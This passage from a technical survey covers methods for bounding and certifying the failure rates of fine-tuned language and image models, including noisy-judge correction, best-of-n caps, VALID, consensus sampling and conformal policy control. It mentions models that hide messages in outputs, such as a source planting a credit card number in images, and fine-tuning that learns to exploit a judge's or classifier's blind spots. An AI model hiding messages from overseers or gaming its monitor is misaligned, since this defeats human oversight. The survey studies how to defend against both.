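For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 draws to come within a factor of ten of the reference value 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including the computation used to train q, the method reduced total computation by a factor of about 950.

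The method saved much less computation when the event required three tokens in any order. For the rarest such event (probability about 4 in a million), it used one-eleventh as much computation as plain sampling. For the most common (0.7%), it used about 150 times as much, because training q took far more computation than the few hundred draws plain sampling needed.

Yang and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate from how often q fails and the chi-squared divergence between the original model's failures and q's. They note that a finite sample can badly underestimate this divergence, because the failures that q misses contribute most to it. Similar weights across the sample therefore do not certify that q covers every way the event can happen. Importance sampling works well for finding failures and estimating their rate, but the certified limit still has to come from plain draws or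 from a proof about the weights.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has labelled every output correctly. Let s be the probability that it flags a real failure, and f the probability that it flags a harmless output. The rate at which it flags outputs is then

flagged rate = s a + f (1 - a),

and solving for a gives

a = (flagged rate - f) / (s - f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, estimating s and f from human-labelled outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates and notes that it requires the judge to be better than chance, meaning s is above f.

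Suppose a judge flags 120 of 10,000 outputs, catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs. The corrected failure rate is 0.002/0.79, or 0.25%. If the false alarm rate were 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.88%, and if it were 1.2%, the corrected rate would be zero. When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can therefore change the corrected rate substantially. A confidence interval must account for uncertainty in the judge's detection and false alarm rates as well as in the flagged rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval.

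*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If s is 30% and f is 20%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

When failures are rare, people can check every output the judge flags, which removes false alarms but not the failures the judge misses. If they confirm no failures in n draws, then s a is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, where a is the model's failure rate and s is the share of failures the judge catches. The limit on a is therefore 3/(n s), which is five times as high for a judge that catches a fifth of failures as for one that catches them all. The auditor also needs a lower limit on s. If the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures, s is at least 72% with 95% confidence, and 10,000 draws without a confirmed failure give an upper limit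 on a of 4.2 in 10,000. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%.

Without human labels, a judge's report of no failures does not show that failures are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch the judge reported no failures, just as a judge that never flags anything would have. Its recall on known types of failure was only about 0.2.

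The 100 known failures in the example must resemble the failures of the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an auditor can reuse a judge's error rates for another model only if the judge behaves the same way on both. Reward fine-tuning makes this assumption doubtful. If the judge, or a similar model, supplied the reward, training favoured outputs that the judge accepts, including failures it misses. The auditor should therefore measure s on failures of the fine-tuned model.

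Lamb and colleagues' certificates give an upper bound on a judge's overall error rate, without separating false alarms from misses. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, their tightest certificates for classification errors ranged from 16.9% to 39.5%. A failure goes unflagged only if the judge errs, so the true failure rate is at most the flagged rate plus the judge's error rate. Even if the judge flagged no outputs, the best of these certificates would only show that the failure rate is at most about 17%.

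A much lower error rate would not be enough either, because if a model fails once in a thousand draws, a judge that flags nothing is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The certificates are useful for comparing judges or deciding whether to rely on one for routine filtering, but they do not give the value of s needed to test for rare failures. Lamb and colleagues also note that the certificate for one benchmark, which mixes answers from ten models, covers the mixture, not each model separately.

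### Rates that should equal a chosen value

Sometimes the aim is to match a target rate, such as equal numbers of men and women among the lawyers in a model's stories. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the base model whose averages match chosen targets. Let h(y) be the list of features to control, such as 1 if an image shows a lion and 0 otherwise. If the targets are attainable, the best distribution is

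p(y) proportional to p_base(y) exp(alpha · h(y)),

where alpha contains one number per feature. This is a tilted distribution with reward alpha · h and beta = 1, so calibration becomes reward fine-tuning once the developer knows alpha. To raise a class from 50% to 80%, for example, alpha is log 4 = 1.39. The result is 0.19 nats from the base, which is the minimum that the binary KL bound allows for that change.

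Their "reward loss" estimates alpha from samples of the base model and then trains with the corresponding reward and a KL penalty. Their "relax loss" avoids estimating alpha and instead minimises

(average of h - target)² + lambda KL(p || p_base).

With several features, the first term adds up the squared errors. The penalty stops the model slightly short of the target. In the example, the exact optimum is 74.6% at lambda = 0.1 and 79.3% at lambda = 0.01.

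In simulations, the reward loss usually failed with more than 30 targets, because no reweighting of the base samples could meet them all. The relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000 targets. Rare classes were harder for both. When the task was to halve a class's rate, both methods removed 80 to 90% of the error for a class that made up 1% of outputs, but only about half for one that made up 0.1%.

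Smith and colleagues also tested the methods on real models, including an image generator whose pictures of wild animals were 36% lions and less than 7% foxes and wolves combined. The relax loss reduced the total variation distance between the generator's mix of six animals and equal proportions from 0.306 to 0.101. Image quality fell somewhat, and about 8% of the pictures showed animals outside the wildlife class. The reward loss did not reduce the imbalance.

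Before calibration, only 18% of the lawyers in children's stories written by the language model Gemma-2-9B were women. Calibrating with either loss reduced the imbalance between men and women across the professions used in training. Of six other professions, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced, so a developer cannot assume that calibration carries over to prompts outside the training set.

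Since training leaves some error, the developer has to check the result with fresh samples. A finite sample can show that a rate lies within a stated range, but it can't prove that the rate exactly equals its target. If the lawyer is a woman in 500 of 1,000 stories about lawyers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 46.9% to 53.1%. Each profession needs its own check, because a model could write mostly male lawyers and mostly female nurses and still be balanced overall.

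For the animals, total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any group of labels. Six animals and a label for "none of these" give 126 groups. With the error probability divided among these groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.020 for 10,000 images, so an observed distance of 0.101 would certify a true distance of at most 0.121. Small samples make a model look less balanced than it is. With 100 images, even a perfectly balanced model would show a distance of about 0.09 on average.

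People should label at least part of the final sample. Smith and colleagues used a language model to classify the animals during training, and a generative model trained this way may learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. Checking with the same classifier would not reveal these errors. If the developer trained with several values of lambda and used the final sample to choose the best, the margin must also include the correction for choosing among checkpoints.

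## Limiting likelihood ratios when the model generates

A sampling test can only measure the failure rate that remains after training. An operator can also control how the deployed system selects its outputs, so that a limit holds by construction.

Best-of-n sampling makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the model being sampled, because it can return an output only if that output is among its n draws. The same cap applies to any system that draws at most n outputs from a model and returns one of them, or nothing. It holds on every prompt and for any selection rule, including one that follows a faulty reward.

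### Best-of-n sampling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, calculate the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. Let F(y) be the probability that a base output has a reward no higher than y's, and H(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same reward, the probability of returning y is

F(y)^n - H(y)^n.

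F and H differ by p_base(y), and raising both to the power n multiplies that difference by at most n, so the likelihood ratio is again at most n. With n = 16, an unlikely output at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL bound has a short proof. Rank the base model's outputs by reward along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing from the base model then amounts to picking a uniform random point u on the line, and best-of-n picks the largest of n such points, which has density n u^(n-1). The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is the average of log n + (n - 1) log u. Since log u averages -1/n for the largest point, the result is log n - (n - 1)/n. The output is a function of u, so by the data processing inequality

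KL(best-of-n || base) ≤ log n - (n - 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. It can be far too high when a few outputs are common. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate for long texts, because n draws rarely produce the same text twice.

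At n = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats. The earlier comparison showed that, for a one-in-a-million output, a KL budget of that size is much weaker than the cap. The gap is smaller for more common outputs. The budget alone would let a fine-tuned model produce a one-in-a-thousand output 36% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% for best-of-16.

The cap also prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier example, where the reward's error exceeds t with probability t^-2, a model very close to the base in KL could have an arbitrarily large average error. Under a cap of 16, the worst-case model samples only from the sixteenth of outputs with the largest errors, so its average error is 8, compared with 2 for the base model.

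Best-of-n requires n generations and n reward evaluations per answer, and its returns diminish as n grows. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.8 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.2, while the cap on the likelihood ratio rises from 16 to 1,000.

Two ways to save computation weaken the guarantee. Some developers train a model to imitate best-of-n outputs, but the trained model has no cap on its likelihood ratio. Others select the best of n continuations for each block in turn. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller, but the caps for successive blocks multiply. Choosing among four continuations at each of ten blocks gives a cap of 4^10, about a million.

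### Exact draws from the tilted distribution

Unlike best-of-n, rejection sampling draws exact samples from the tilted distribution p*. The bounds on Z used these samples, and the method can also be used in deployment if the reward has a known maximum, r_max. Each attempt draws y from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) - r_max)/beta), so it returns y with probability p_base(y) exp(r(y)/beta) × exp(-r_max/beta). The last factor is the same for every output, so accepted outputs follow p*.

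The average number of draws is exp(r_max/beta)/Z, which in the three-output example is 6.06 at beta = 1 and 83.7 at beta = 0.25. These are also the smallest valid caps for the two tilted distributions, because output C has the maximum reward. Choosing among n draws gives a cap of n, so a rule must choose among at least 84 base outputs to reproduce the beta = 0.25 distribution exactly.

An operator can limit the number of attempts and abstain when all of them fail. The returned answers still follow p* exactly. To abstain on at most 1% of requests, the operator must allow 26 attempts at beta = 1 and 384 at beta = 0.25. If the reward model's scores have no maximum, the operator can clip them at a chosen value, and the sampler then draws exactly from the target distribution for the clipped reward.

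### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws a fixed number n of outputs from the base model and selects one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/beta). A very small beta gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the base model.

To bound its distance from p*, suppose y is one of the draws. The method selects it with probability exp(r(y)/beta) divided by the sum of all n weights. The other n - 1 weights average Z, and the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. Writing p_soft for the method's distribution and w(y) for p*(y)/p_base(y), this gives

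p*(y) / p_soft(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y) - 1)/n.

Now take logarithms and average over p*. The average of w under p* is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of p* from the base, and a logarithm's average is at most the logarithm of the average, so

KL(p* || p_soft) ≤ log(1 + chi-squared/n).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the chi-squared divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2 beta)). With 1,000 draws, the bound on the error is about 0.04 nats at beta = 0.2 and 1.9 nats at beta = 0.1. Lowering the bound to 0.04 nats at beta = 0.1 would take about 150,000 draws. The paper proves that the error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of draws.

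By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.04 nats means the total variation distance from p* is at most about 0.13. This barely constrains the probabilities of rare outputs. The cap on the likelihood ratio relative to the base model is more useful for them, and it can be much lower than n. At beta = 0.2, one output's weight is at most 148 and each of the other 999 weights is at least 1. The method therefore selects a given draw with probability at most 12.9%, so the cap is 129 instead of 1,000.

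Rejection sampling at beta = 0.2 is exact and takes at most 148 draws on average, so it is usually the better choice when the maximum reward is known. Soft best-of-n doesn't require the maximum, never abstains, and can generate all its draws in parallel.

### GUARD and hard constraints

Some requirements are pass-or-fail, such as that a reply must not contain a customer's address. For these, the natural target is the base model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass. Sampling from the base model until an output passes gives this distribution exactly, but it is slow if few outputs pass.

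*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) explains that training can't replace the check because standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. Blocking a forbidden word during generation meets the requirement, but it distorts the distribution, because texts that were leading up to the word must continue another way.

For some constraints that are easy to check, no efficient token-by-token model has the target distribution, assuming P ≠ NP (that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find). The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle and a proposed solution, with a check that only correct solutions pass. A model with the target distribution would write only solvable puzzles, so we could use its probabilities to tell whether any given puzzle had a solution.

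Their method, GUARD, fine-tunes a model q to approximate the target g, then draws from q until an output passes. Let A be the fraction of q's outputs that pass. On those outputs, the final distribution g' is q(y)/A, and substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(g || q) = KL(g || g') + log(1/A).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that reduces the left-hand side limits both the distortion of the final distribution and the number of draws.

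In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30-token texts containing the string "amazing". Training raised the pass rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, so the average number of draws needed to get one passing text fell from 435 to 2.4. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the pass rate, but the texts were less varied and mostly had "amazing" near the beginning. In a second test, GPT-2 had to give sad stories a happy ending, and training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

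Every output passes the check, but any failures the check misses become 1/A times as likely as under q (2.4 times in the first test). GUARD also doesn't cap the likelihood ratio relative to the base model, because q is an ordinary fine-tuned network.

### VALID and a reference that ignores the prompt

VALID is the sampling procedure behind the domain certificates of Emde and colleagues. It combines a capable model L with their small reference model, the guide G, which never sees the prompt. The system draws an answer y of N tokens from L and accepts it if

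log2(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where the operator chooses the threshold k. After T rejections it abstains.

If the system accepts y, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Each attempt produces y with probability at most L(y | x), and there are at most T attempts, so for every prompt the probability of returning y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L almost certain to write a forbidden text, the ratio exceeds the threshold and the system rejects the text.

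The bound is strong when the guide gives the text a low enough probability. With k = 5 and T = 1, if the guide gives a 50-token text an average (geometric mean) probability of 1/64 per token, the bound is 2^-50, or about one in 10^15. If that average is 1/16, the bound is 2^50, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k to reject 10% of suitable texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below 10^-10 in each case. The medical system used an 8-billion-parameter model and a 184-million-parameter guide. It scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical questions without a certificate. Counting only correct answers that VALID accepted, it scored 66.7% with a limit of 10^-5 per forbidden text and 47.7% with a limit of 10^-10. They suggest a limit between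 these two, 10^-9, for a busy service.

The limits in these tests cover a finite list of forbidden texts. For 50-token answers with k = 5, an auditor cannot get a useful bound on the total probability of off-topic answers by sampling the guide and measuring how often it goes off topic, because the bound multiplies that rate by 2^250.

Another problem is that the guide doesn't take the prompt as input. It therefore gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing tax returns, where the answer is reasonable, or showering, where it is not. Emde and colleagues also expect a small guide to fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical assistant from discussing tax fraud without ensuring that its medical advice is right.

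### Consensus among several models

If an operator has several models and does not know which ones are safe, the safest of them can serve as the reference. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with m models and a number s of them that the operator hopes are safe. In each round, the system picks a model at random, draws an output y and computes the probability that every model gives it. It accepts y with probability

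(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all m probabilities).

After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

The probability of drawing y in one round is the average of the probabilities that the m models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of these, which is no higher than the average over any s of the models. Summing over all bad outputs and over R rounds shows that the system's failure rate is at most R times the average failure rate of the s safest models. The bound holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to define a bad output in advance.

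Suppose two of three models each fail once in a million draws and the third always fails. Choosing a model at random would fail a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 fails at most 10 times in a million.

How often the system abstains depends on how much the models agree. Let V be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. Each round accepts with probability V, so the system abstains with probability (1 - V)^R after R rounds. If the two safe models overlap by 20% (the smaller of their two probabilities, summed over all outputs, is 0.2), then V is at least 0.1, and the system abstains on up to 35% of requests with ten rounds. Lowering this bound on abstentions below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the bound on failures to 44 in a million.

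Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on failures that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. They prove that the dishonest models can influence the output by at most log2(R + 1) bits, or 2.3 bits when R = 4. In their test, one of three image sources encoded a 67-bit credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling returned none of these pictures in 30 trials at any R from 1 to 4. It abstained in 37% of trials at R = 1 and in none at R = 4. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model and therefore overlapped completely. With 30 trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to 12%.

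Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts. The bound also offers little protection against a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) that works on all the models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. When every round fails, it returns one of the rejected candidates. This adds at most (1 - V)^R to the limit on the failure rate, where V is the probability that a round succeeds and R is the number of rounds. The paper treats this term as negligible, but if V is 0.01, sixteen rounds all fail 85% of the time.

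An operator can also apply consensus sampling to just the base model and its fine-tuned version, with s = 1. The failure rate is then at most R times that of the safer model, and V is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models. In the three-output example at beta = 0.25, the sampler abstains 12% of the time with sixteen rounds. Output C makes up 8% of the answers, compared with 84% for the fine-tuned model, so most of the reward gain is lost.

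If the base model is trusted, a simpler rule avoids abstention. The system draws one output y from the fine-tuned model and keeps it with probability 15 p_base(y)/p(y), or always if that number exceeds 1. If it rejects that output, it returns a fresh draw from the base model. The first step returns y with probability at most 15 p_base(y) and the second adds at most p_base(y), so the system returns y with probability at most 16 p_base(y). In the same example, this rule gets an average reward of 0.51 with at most two generations, while best-of-16 from the base model gets 0.96 with sixteen.

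### Limiting the change at each token

A system can also limit the change as it generates text. Before each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates and rescales the scores into probabilities. Adding delta to the logits therefore tilts the next-token distribution by exp(delta).

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the logits change by delta, the resulting KL divergence is the integral from 0 to 1 of t times the variance of delta, where the variance is taken under the distribution reached after a fraction t of the change. The paper proves that this variance is at most the sum of the squared logit changes, so the KL divergence is at most half that sum.

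This bound can be loose for a large vocabulary. If D is the difference between the largest and smallest change, the variance is also at most D²/4, so the KL divergence per token is at most D²/8. With changes of up to 0.05 in either direction on 50,257 tokens, the sum-of-squares bound is 63 nats per token, while the D²/8 bound is 0.00125 nats.

KL adds up over tokens, so an answer of N tokens has a total KL of at most N D²/8. With D = 0.1, a 500-token answer has a KL of at most 0.63 nats from the base model on any prompt. But the likelihood ratio can grow by a factor of exp(D) at each token, so the cap for the whole answer is exp(50), about 5 × 10^21. Lowering that cap to 16 would require D to be at most 0.0055.

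An operator can enforce the KL limit on a fine-tuned model by running both networks at each token and clipping the difference between their logits. Entesari and colleagues instead search for changes that raise the reward of a fixed model, while penalizing the estimated KL divergence. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the final divergence was 47.5 nats with their penalty and 162 nats without one, measured on texts from the unsteered model. The highest reward found in 256 generations averaged 9.60 with their method and 8.89 with best-of-256, whose KL divergence is provably at most 4.55 nats.

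When answers are long and the cap M on their likelihood ratio is small, a running budget works better than a fixed limit per token because it can be used on the few tokens where the fine-tuned model differs most from the base model. The budget starts at log M, which is 2.77 for M = 16, and the system subtracts each token's log likelihood ratio as it writes. Before each token, the system blends the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the base model's until no possible next token has a log ratio above the remaining budget. The total log ratio therefore never exceeds log M, so the cap holds for the whole answer.

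### Comparing the procedures

In the table, N is the number of tokens in an answer.

| Procedure | Access needed | Reference | Guarantee | Compute per answer | Abstains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Samples and a reward | Base model | Cap of n, and KL at most log n - (n - 1)/n | n generations | No |
| Rejection sampling | Samples and a reward with a known maximum | Tilted distribution | Exact match | exp(r_max/beta)/Z generations on average | Only if attempts are limited |
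| Soft best-of-n | Samples and a reward | Tilted distribution | KL at most log(1 + chi-squared/n), plus a cap of n relative to the base | n generations | No |
| GUARD | Samples from a fine-tuned model and a check | The check | No output that fails the check | 1/A generations on average, plus training | Only if attempts are limited |
| VALID | Likelihoods from the model and a guide | Guide model | Each output at most 2^(kN) T G(y), for every prompt | Up to T generations | Yes |
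| Consensus sampling | Likelihoods from m models | The s safest models | Failure rate at most R times their average | Up to R generations, each scored by m models | Yes |
| Clipped logits | Logits from both models | Base model | KL at most N D²/8 | One generation with two networks | No |

The methods that need only samples also work for image generators whose likelihoods are too hard to compute. Best-of-n is the simplest way to get a small cap, and the compute it needs is predictable. If the n draws come from a fine-tuned model, the cap is relative to that model. If that model already has a cap M relative to the base, the two caps multiply, so best-of-4 on a model with a cap of 16 gives a cap of 64 relative to the base.

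A small cap also limits how much of the fine-tuning an operator can use, because a cap of M allows a KL divergence of at most log M. Song and colleagues, for example, trained a summarisation model to 27.1 nats from its base. If the system kept each draw with probability 15 p_base(y)/p(y) and otherwise returned the base model's answer, it would keep an output with a log ratio of 27.1 about once in 39 billion draws. An operator who wants both a small cap and the benefits of fine-tuning has to train a model that stays much closer to the base. The acceptable cap depends on the base model's failure rate, which the operator can estimate from calibration data.

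The guarantees apply to one response at a time. If the base model produces a harmful output once in a million draws, a system with a cap of 16 may produce it in up to 1.6% of sessions in which a user asks the same question 1,000 times. Abstention adds a similar problem, because a user who repeats a request gets a new set of attempts after every refusal.

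## Setting the limit from calibration data

A fixed cap limits how much more often a fine-tuned model can fail than its base model, but the operator still has to choose the cap. Most operators instead start with a failure rate they can accept. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled outputs of the base model as calibration data to turn that rate into a limit on the fine-tuned model. The method extends conformal risk control, which can set the threshold of a filter.

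### Conformal risk control

Suppose a classifier gives each answer a risk score, and the system withholds every answer whose score reaches a cut-off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose such a cut-off from n labelled answers. A bad answer that gets through has a loss of 1, and every other answer has a loss of 0. The operator uses the highest cut-off for which

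(sum of losses + L_max) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

Here L_max is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for a filter, and alpha is the tolerated failure rate. The expected loss on the next answer is then at most alpha.

To see why, imagine pooling the next answer with the n labelled ones and choosing the highest cut-off at which the pool's average loss is at most alpha. If all the answers come from the same distribution, the next answer is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its expected loss at that cut-off is at most alpha. The operator doesn't know the next answer's label, so they assume its loss is L_max, the worst case. This can only lower the cut-off, and a lower cut-off never lets more bad answers through.

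For alpha = 1%, the rule needs 99 labelled answers if no bad one gets through, because 1/(99 + 1) is 1%. The exact binomial test needs 299 answers with no failures to establish the same limit at 95% confidence. Conformal risk control needs fewer because its guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 answers, the rule places the cut-off at the lowest score among the bad answers in the sample. If no two scores are equal and at least 3% of all answers are bad, the filtered system's true failure rate exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration samples and exceeds 3% for about 5%.

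The proof also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Suppose a medical answer contains four claims, and only the one with the highest confidence score is false. Without a filter, 25% of the claims are false. A strict filter that keeps only the highest-scoring claim raises this to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise like this as the filter becomes stricter, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

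### Clipping the fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model raises a similar problem. The operator cannot make a given output less harmful, only less frequent. Prinster and colleagues do this by clipping the model's probabilities at b times those of a model they call the safe policy, which here is the base model:

p_b(y) = min(p(y), b p_base(y)) / S.

The retained share S is the sum of the clipped probabilities, so dividing by it makes them add up to one. The division also raises the cap on the likelihood ratio from b to b/S. If b = 4 and half the probability remains after clipping, the cap is 8. (The paper writes beta for b, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

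In the three-output example, take the tilted distribution at beta = 0.25 as the fine-tuned model. The table shows what clipping does to it.

| b | Retained share S | Output A | Output B | Output C | Cap b/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 (base model) | 0.028 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.716 | 0.255 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.679 | 0.197 | 19.7 |
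| 83.7 (fine-tuned model) | 1 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 83.7 |

If C is the bad output, the failure rate rises steadily with b. If B is the bad output, the rate rises from 9% to 72% and then falls to 14% as b increases. Because a larger b is not always riskier, the proof for filters does not apply.

To generate from the clipped model, the system draws an output from the fine-tuned model, accepts it with probability min(1, b p_base(y)/p(y)), and repeats until it accepts one. This takes 1/S draws on average, or two when half the probability remains. The system can also draw from the base model and accept with probability min(1, p(y)/(b p_base(y))). This takes b/S draws on average, which is fewer only when b is below 1.

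### Choosing b

The calibration data come from the base model, so the method has to reweight them to estimate the clipped model's failure rate. If calibration output y_i has a likelihood ratio r_i = p(y_i)/p_base(y_i), the clipped model produces it w_i = min(r_i, b)/S times as often as the base model does. The rule for filters becomes

(sum of w_i × loss_i + w_max × L_max) / (sum of w_i + w_max) ≤ alpha,

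where w_max is the largest weight the next output could have. If all weights are 1, this is the original rule.

The algorithm tries values of b in increasing order, starting near the base model, and stops at the first one that breaks the rule. It uses the last value that passed, even if a much larger one would look safe. Picking the largest value that looks safe would introduce the same bias as releasing the checkpoint that tests best.

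Suppose b = 4 and S = 0.5, so the largest weight is 8, and none of the calibration outputs is a failure. For alpha = 1%, the rule requires

8 / (sum of w_i + 8) ≤ 0.01,

so the weights must add up to at least 792. Since weights average 1 over the base model's outputs, this takes about 800 clean calibration points. Certifying a rate of one in a million with the same cap would take about 8 million.

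A failure in the calibration data raises the required sum of weights by an amount that depends on the failure's own weight. If the fine-tuned model makes that failure eight times as common, the required sum doubles to 1,592. If it makes the failure half as common, the sum rises only to 842.

The weighted rule can give a tighter bound on the failure rate than multiplying the base model's rate by a fixed cap. Suppose the base model fails on 72 of 8,000 calibration outputs, or 0.9%, and clipped fine-tuning makes each of these failures half as likely. With a cap of 8, the fixed-cap bound is 8 × 0.9% = 7.2%. The weighted rule gives (36 + 8)/8,008 = 0.55%, which meets a target of 1%.

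### The theorem and its conditions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the next output's expected loss is at most

alpha + max(alpha, L_max - alpha) × epsilon.

Epsilon measures how sensitive the choice of b is to a single data point. If we compute b twice from the calibration outputs together with the next output, leaving out a different output each time, epsilon is a bound on the expected difference between the two values, divided by the smaller of them.

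The second term matters when the target is low. For alpha = 1% and a pass-or-fail loss, an epsilon of 0.01 raises the limit to 1.99%. Keeping the limit below 1.1% requires an epsilon of about 0.001. If the algorithm's grid doubles b at each step, one step counts as a difference of 1, so at that epsilon, replacing a point can change the choice by one step at most about once in a thousand times. The theorem does not give the size of epsilon for a particular model. For filters, the paper gives a correction that lowers the target in advance to offset the instability, and it states that a similar result holds for policy control.

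The extra term appears because b depends on which outputs are in the calibration set. The proof again pools the calibration data with the next output, and the weights now give each member's probability of being the next one. If b were the same whichever member came next, the expected loss would be at most alpha. A small change in b has a small effect. Raising b by 1% raises each clipped probability, and S, by at most 1%, so no output's final probability changes by more than about 1%.

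The guarantee requires that the base model's true expected loss already be at most alpha and that losses lie between 0 and L_max. All the models must be able to produce the same outputs, but this condition may fail if decoding excludes unlikely tokens. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the base model into the fine-tuned one to help ensure it holds. Fine-tuning must not have used the calibration data, the prompts must keep the same distribution, and the likelihoods must be exact for the deployed settings.

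The calibration data must also pass the rule at the smallest b, where the clipped model equals the base model. With 5 failures in 500 outputs, the rule gives 6/501 = 1.2%, so a target of 1% fails even at the smallest b, and the algorithm returns the base model. If the base model is not trustworthy, for example because it behaves differently in situations missing from the calibration data, the method has the same problem.

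*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves related guarantees that also cover several parameters at once. These apply to parameters that change the loss, such as a filter's threshold, whereas b changes which outputs the model produces.

### What the experiments approximate

The theorem assumes exact weights. After several rounds of updates, computing these would require summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, which is infeasible. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier models, and they estimate the maximum weight from a sample of outputs. The theorem therefore does not cover their policy-control experiments, although the results are evidence that the method works.

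Underestimating the maximum weight makes the certificate too optimistic. If the largest weight in the sample is 2 and the true maximum is 8, about 200 clean calibration points appear to be enough when the rule requires 800.

An operator can avoid both approximations in the first round, when all the calibration data come from the base model. The exact weights are then the likelihood ratios above, and none can exceed b/S. For a single prompt, S cancels from the rule because it divides every weight.

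With many prompts, S no longer cancels. If b = 4, the cap is 8 for a prompt that retains half its probability and 80 for one that retains 5%. The published pseudocode uses a single S. If the two prompts are equally common, their average S is 0.275, which implies a cap of 14.5 and gives too little weight to failures on the second prompt. An operator who resamples from a language model until an answer passes therefore needs a reliable S for each calibration prompt and a maximum weight that covers every prompt.

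### Results on medical answers, active learning and sequence design

In their medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested their extension of risk control to non-monotonic losses, not the clipped model. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the results cover only the errors it detected.

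In active learning, a program chooses which data points to label next. The experiment used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, with artificial rules that marked some records as infeasible. Conformal policy control kept the share of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases lower than without the limit. The runs began with about ten calibration points. Even if all ten are feasible, a 20% target allows a maximum weight of 2.5, so the program had to stay close to its starting distribution at first.

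The sequence-design experiment is closest to reward fine-tuning. A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, scored by a synthetic function that imitates the constraints of designing biological molecules. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model with DPO on the results. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. The clipped models kept this share under control while their scores continued to improve. At tolerances above 60%, they scored slightly better than the uncontrolled model, probably because they wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

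These results concern common failures. A tolerance of 20% or 60% suits a search in which a failed proposal does little harm, but results at those tolerances don't show how well the approximate weights work for failures at a rate of one in 10,000.

### Testing the finished model instead

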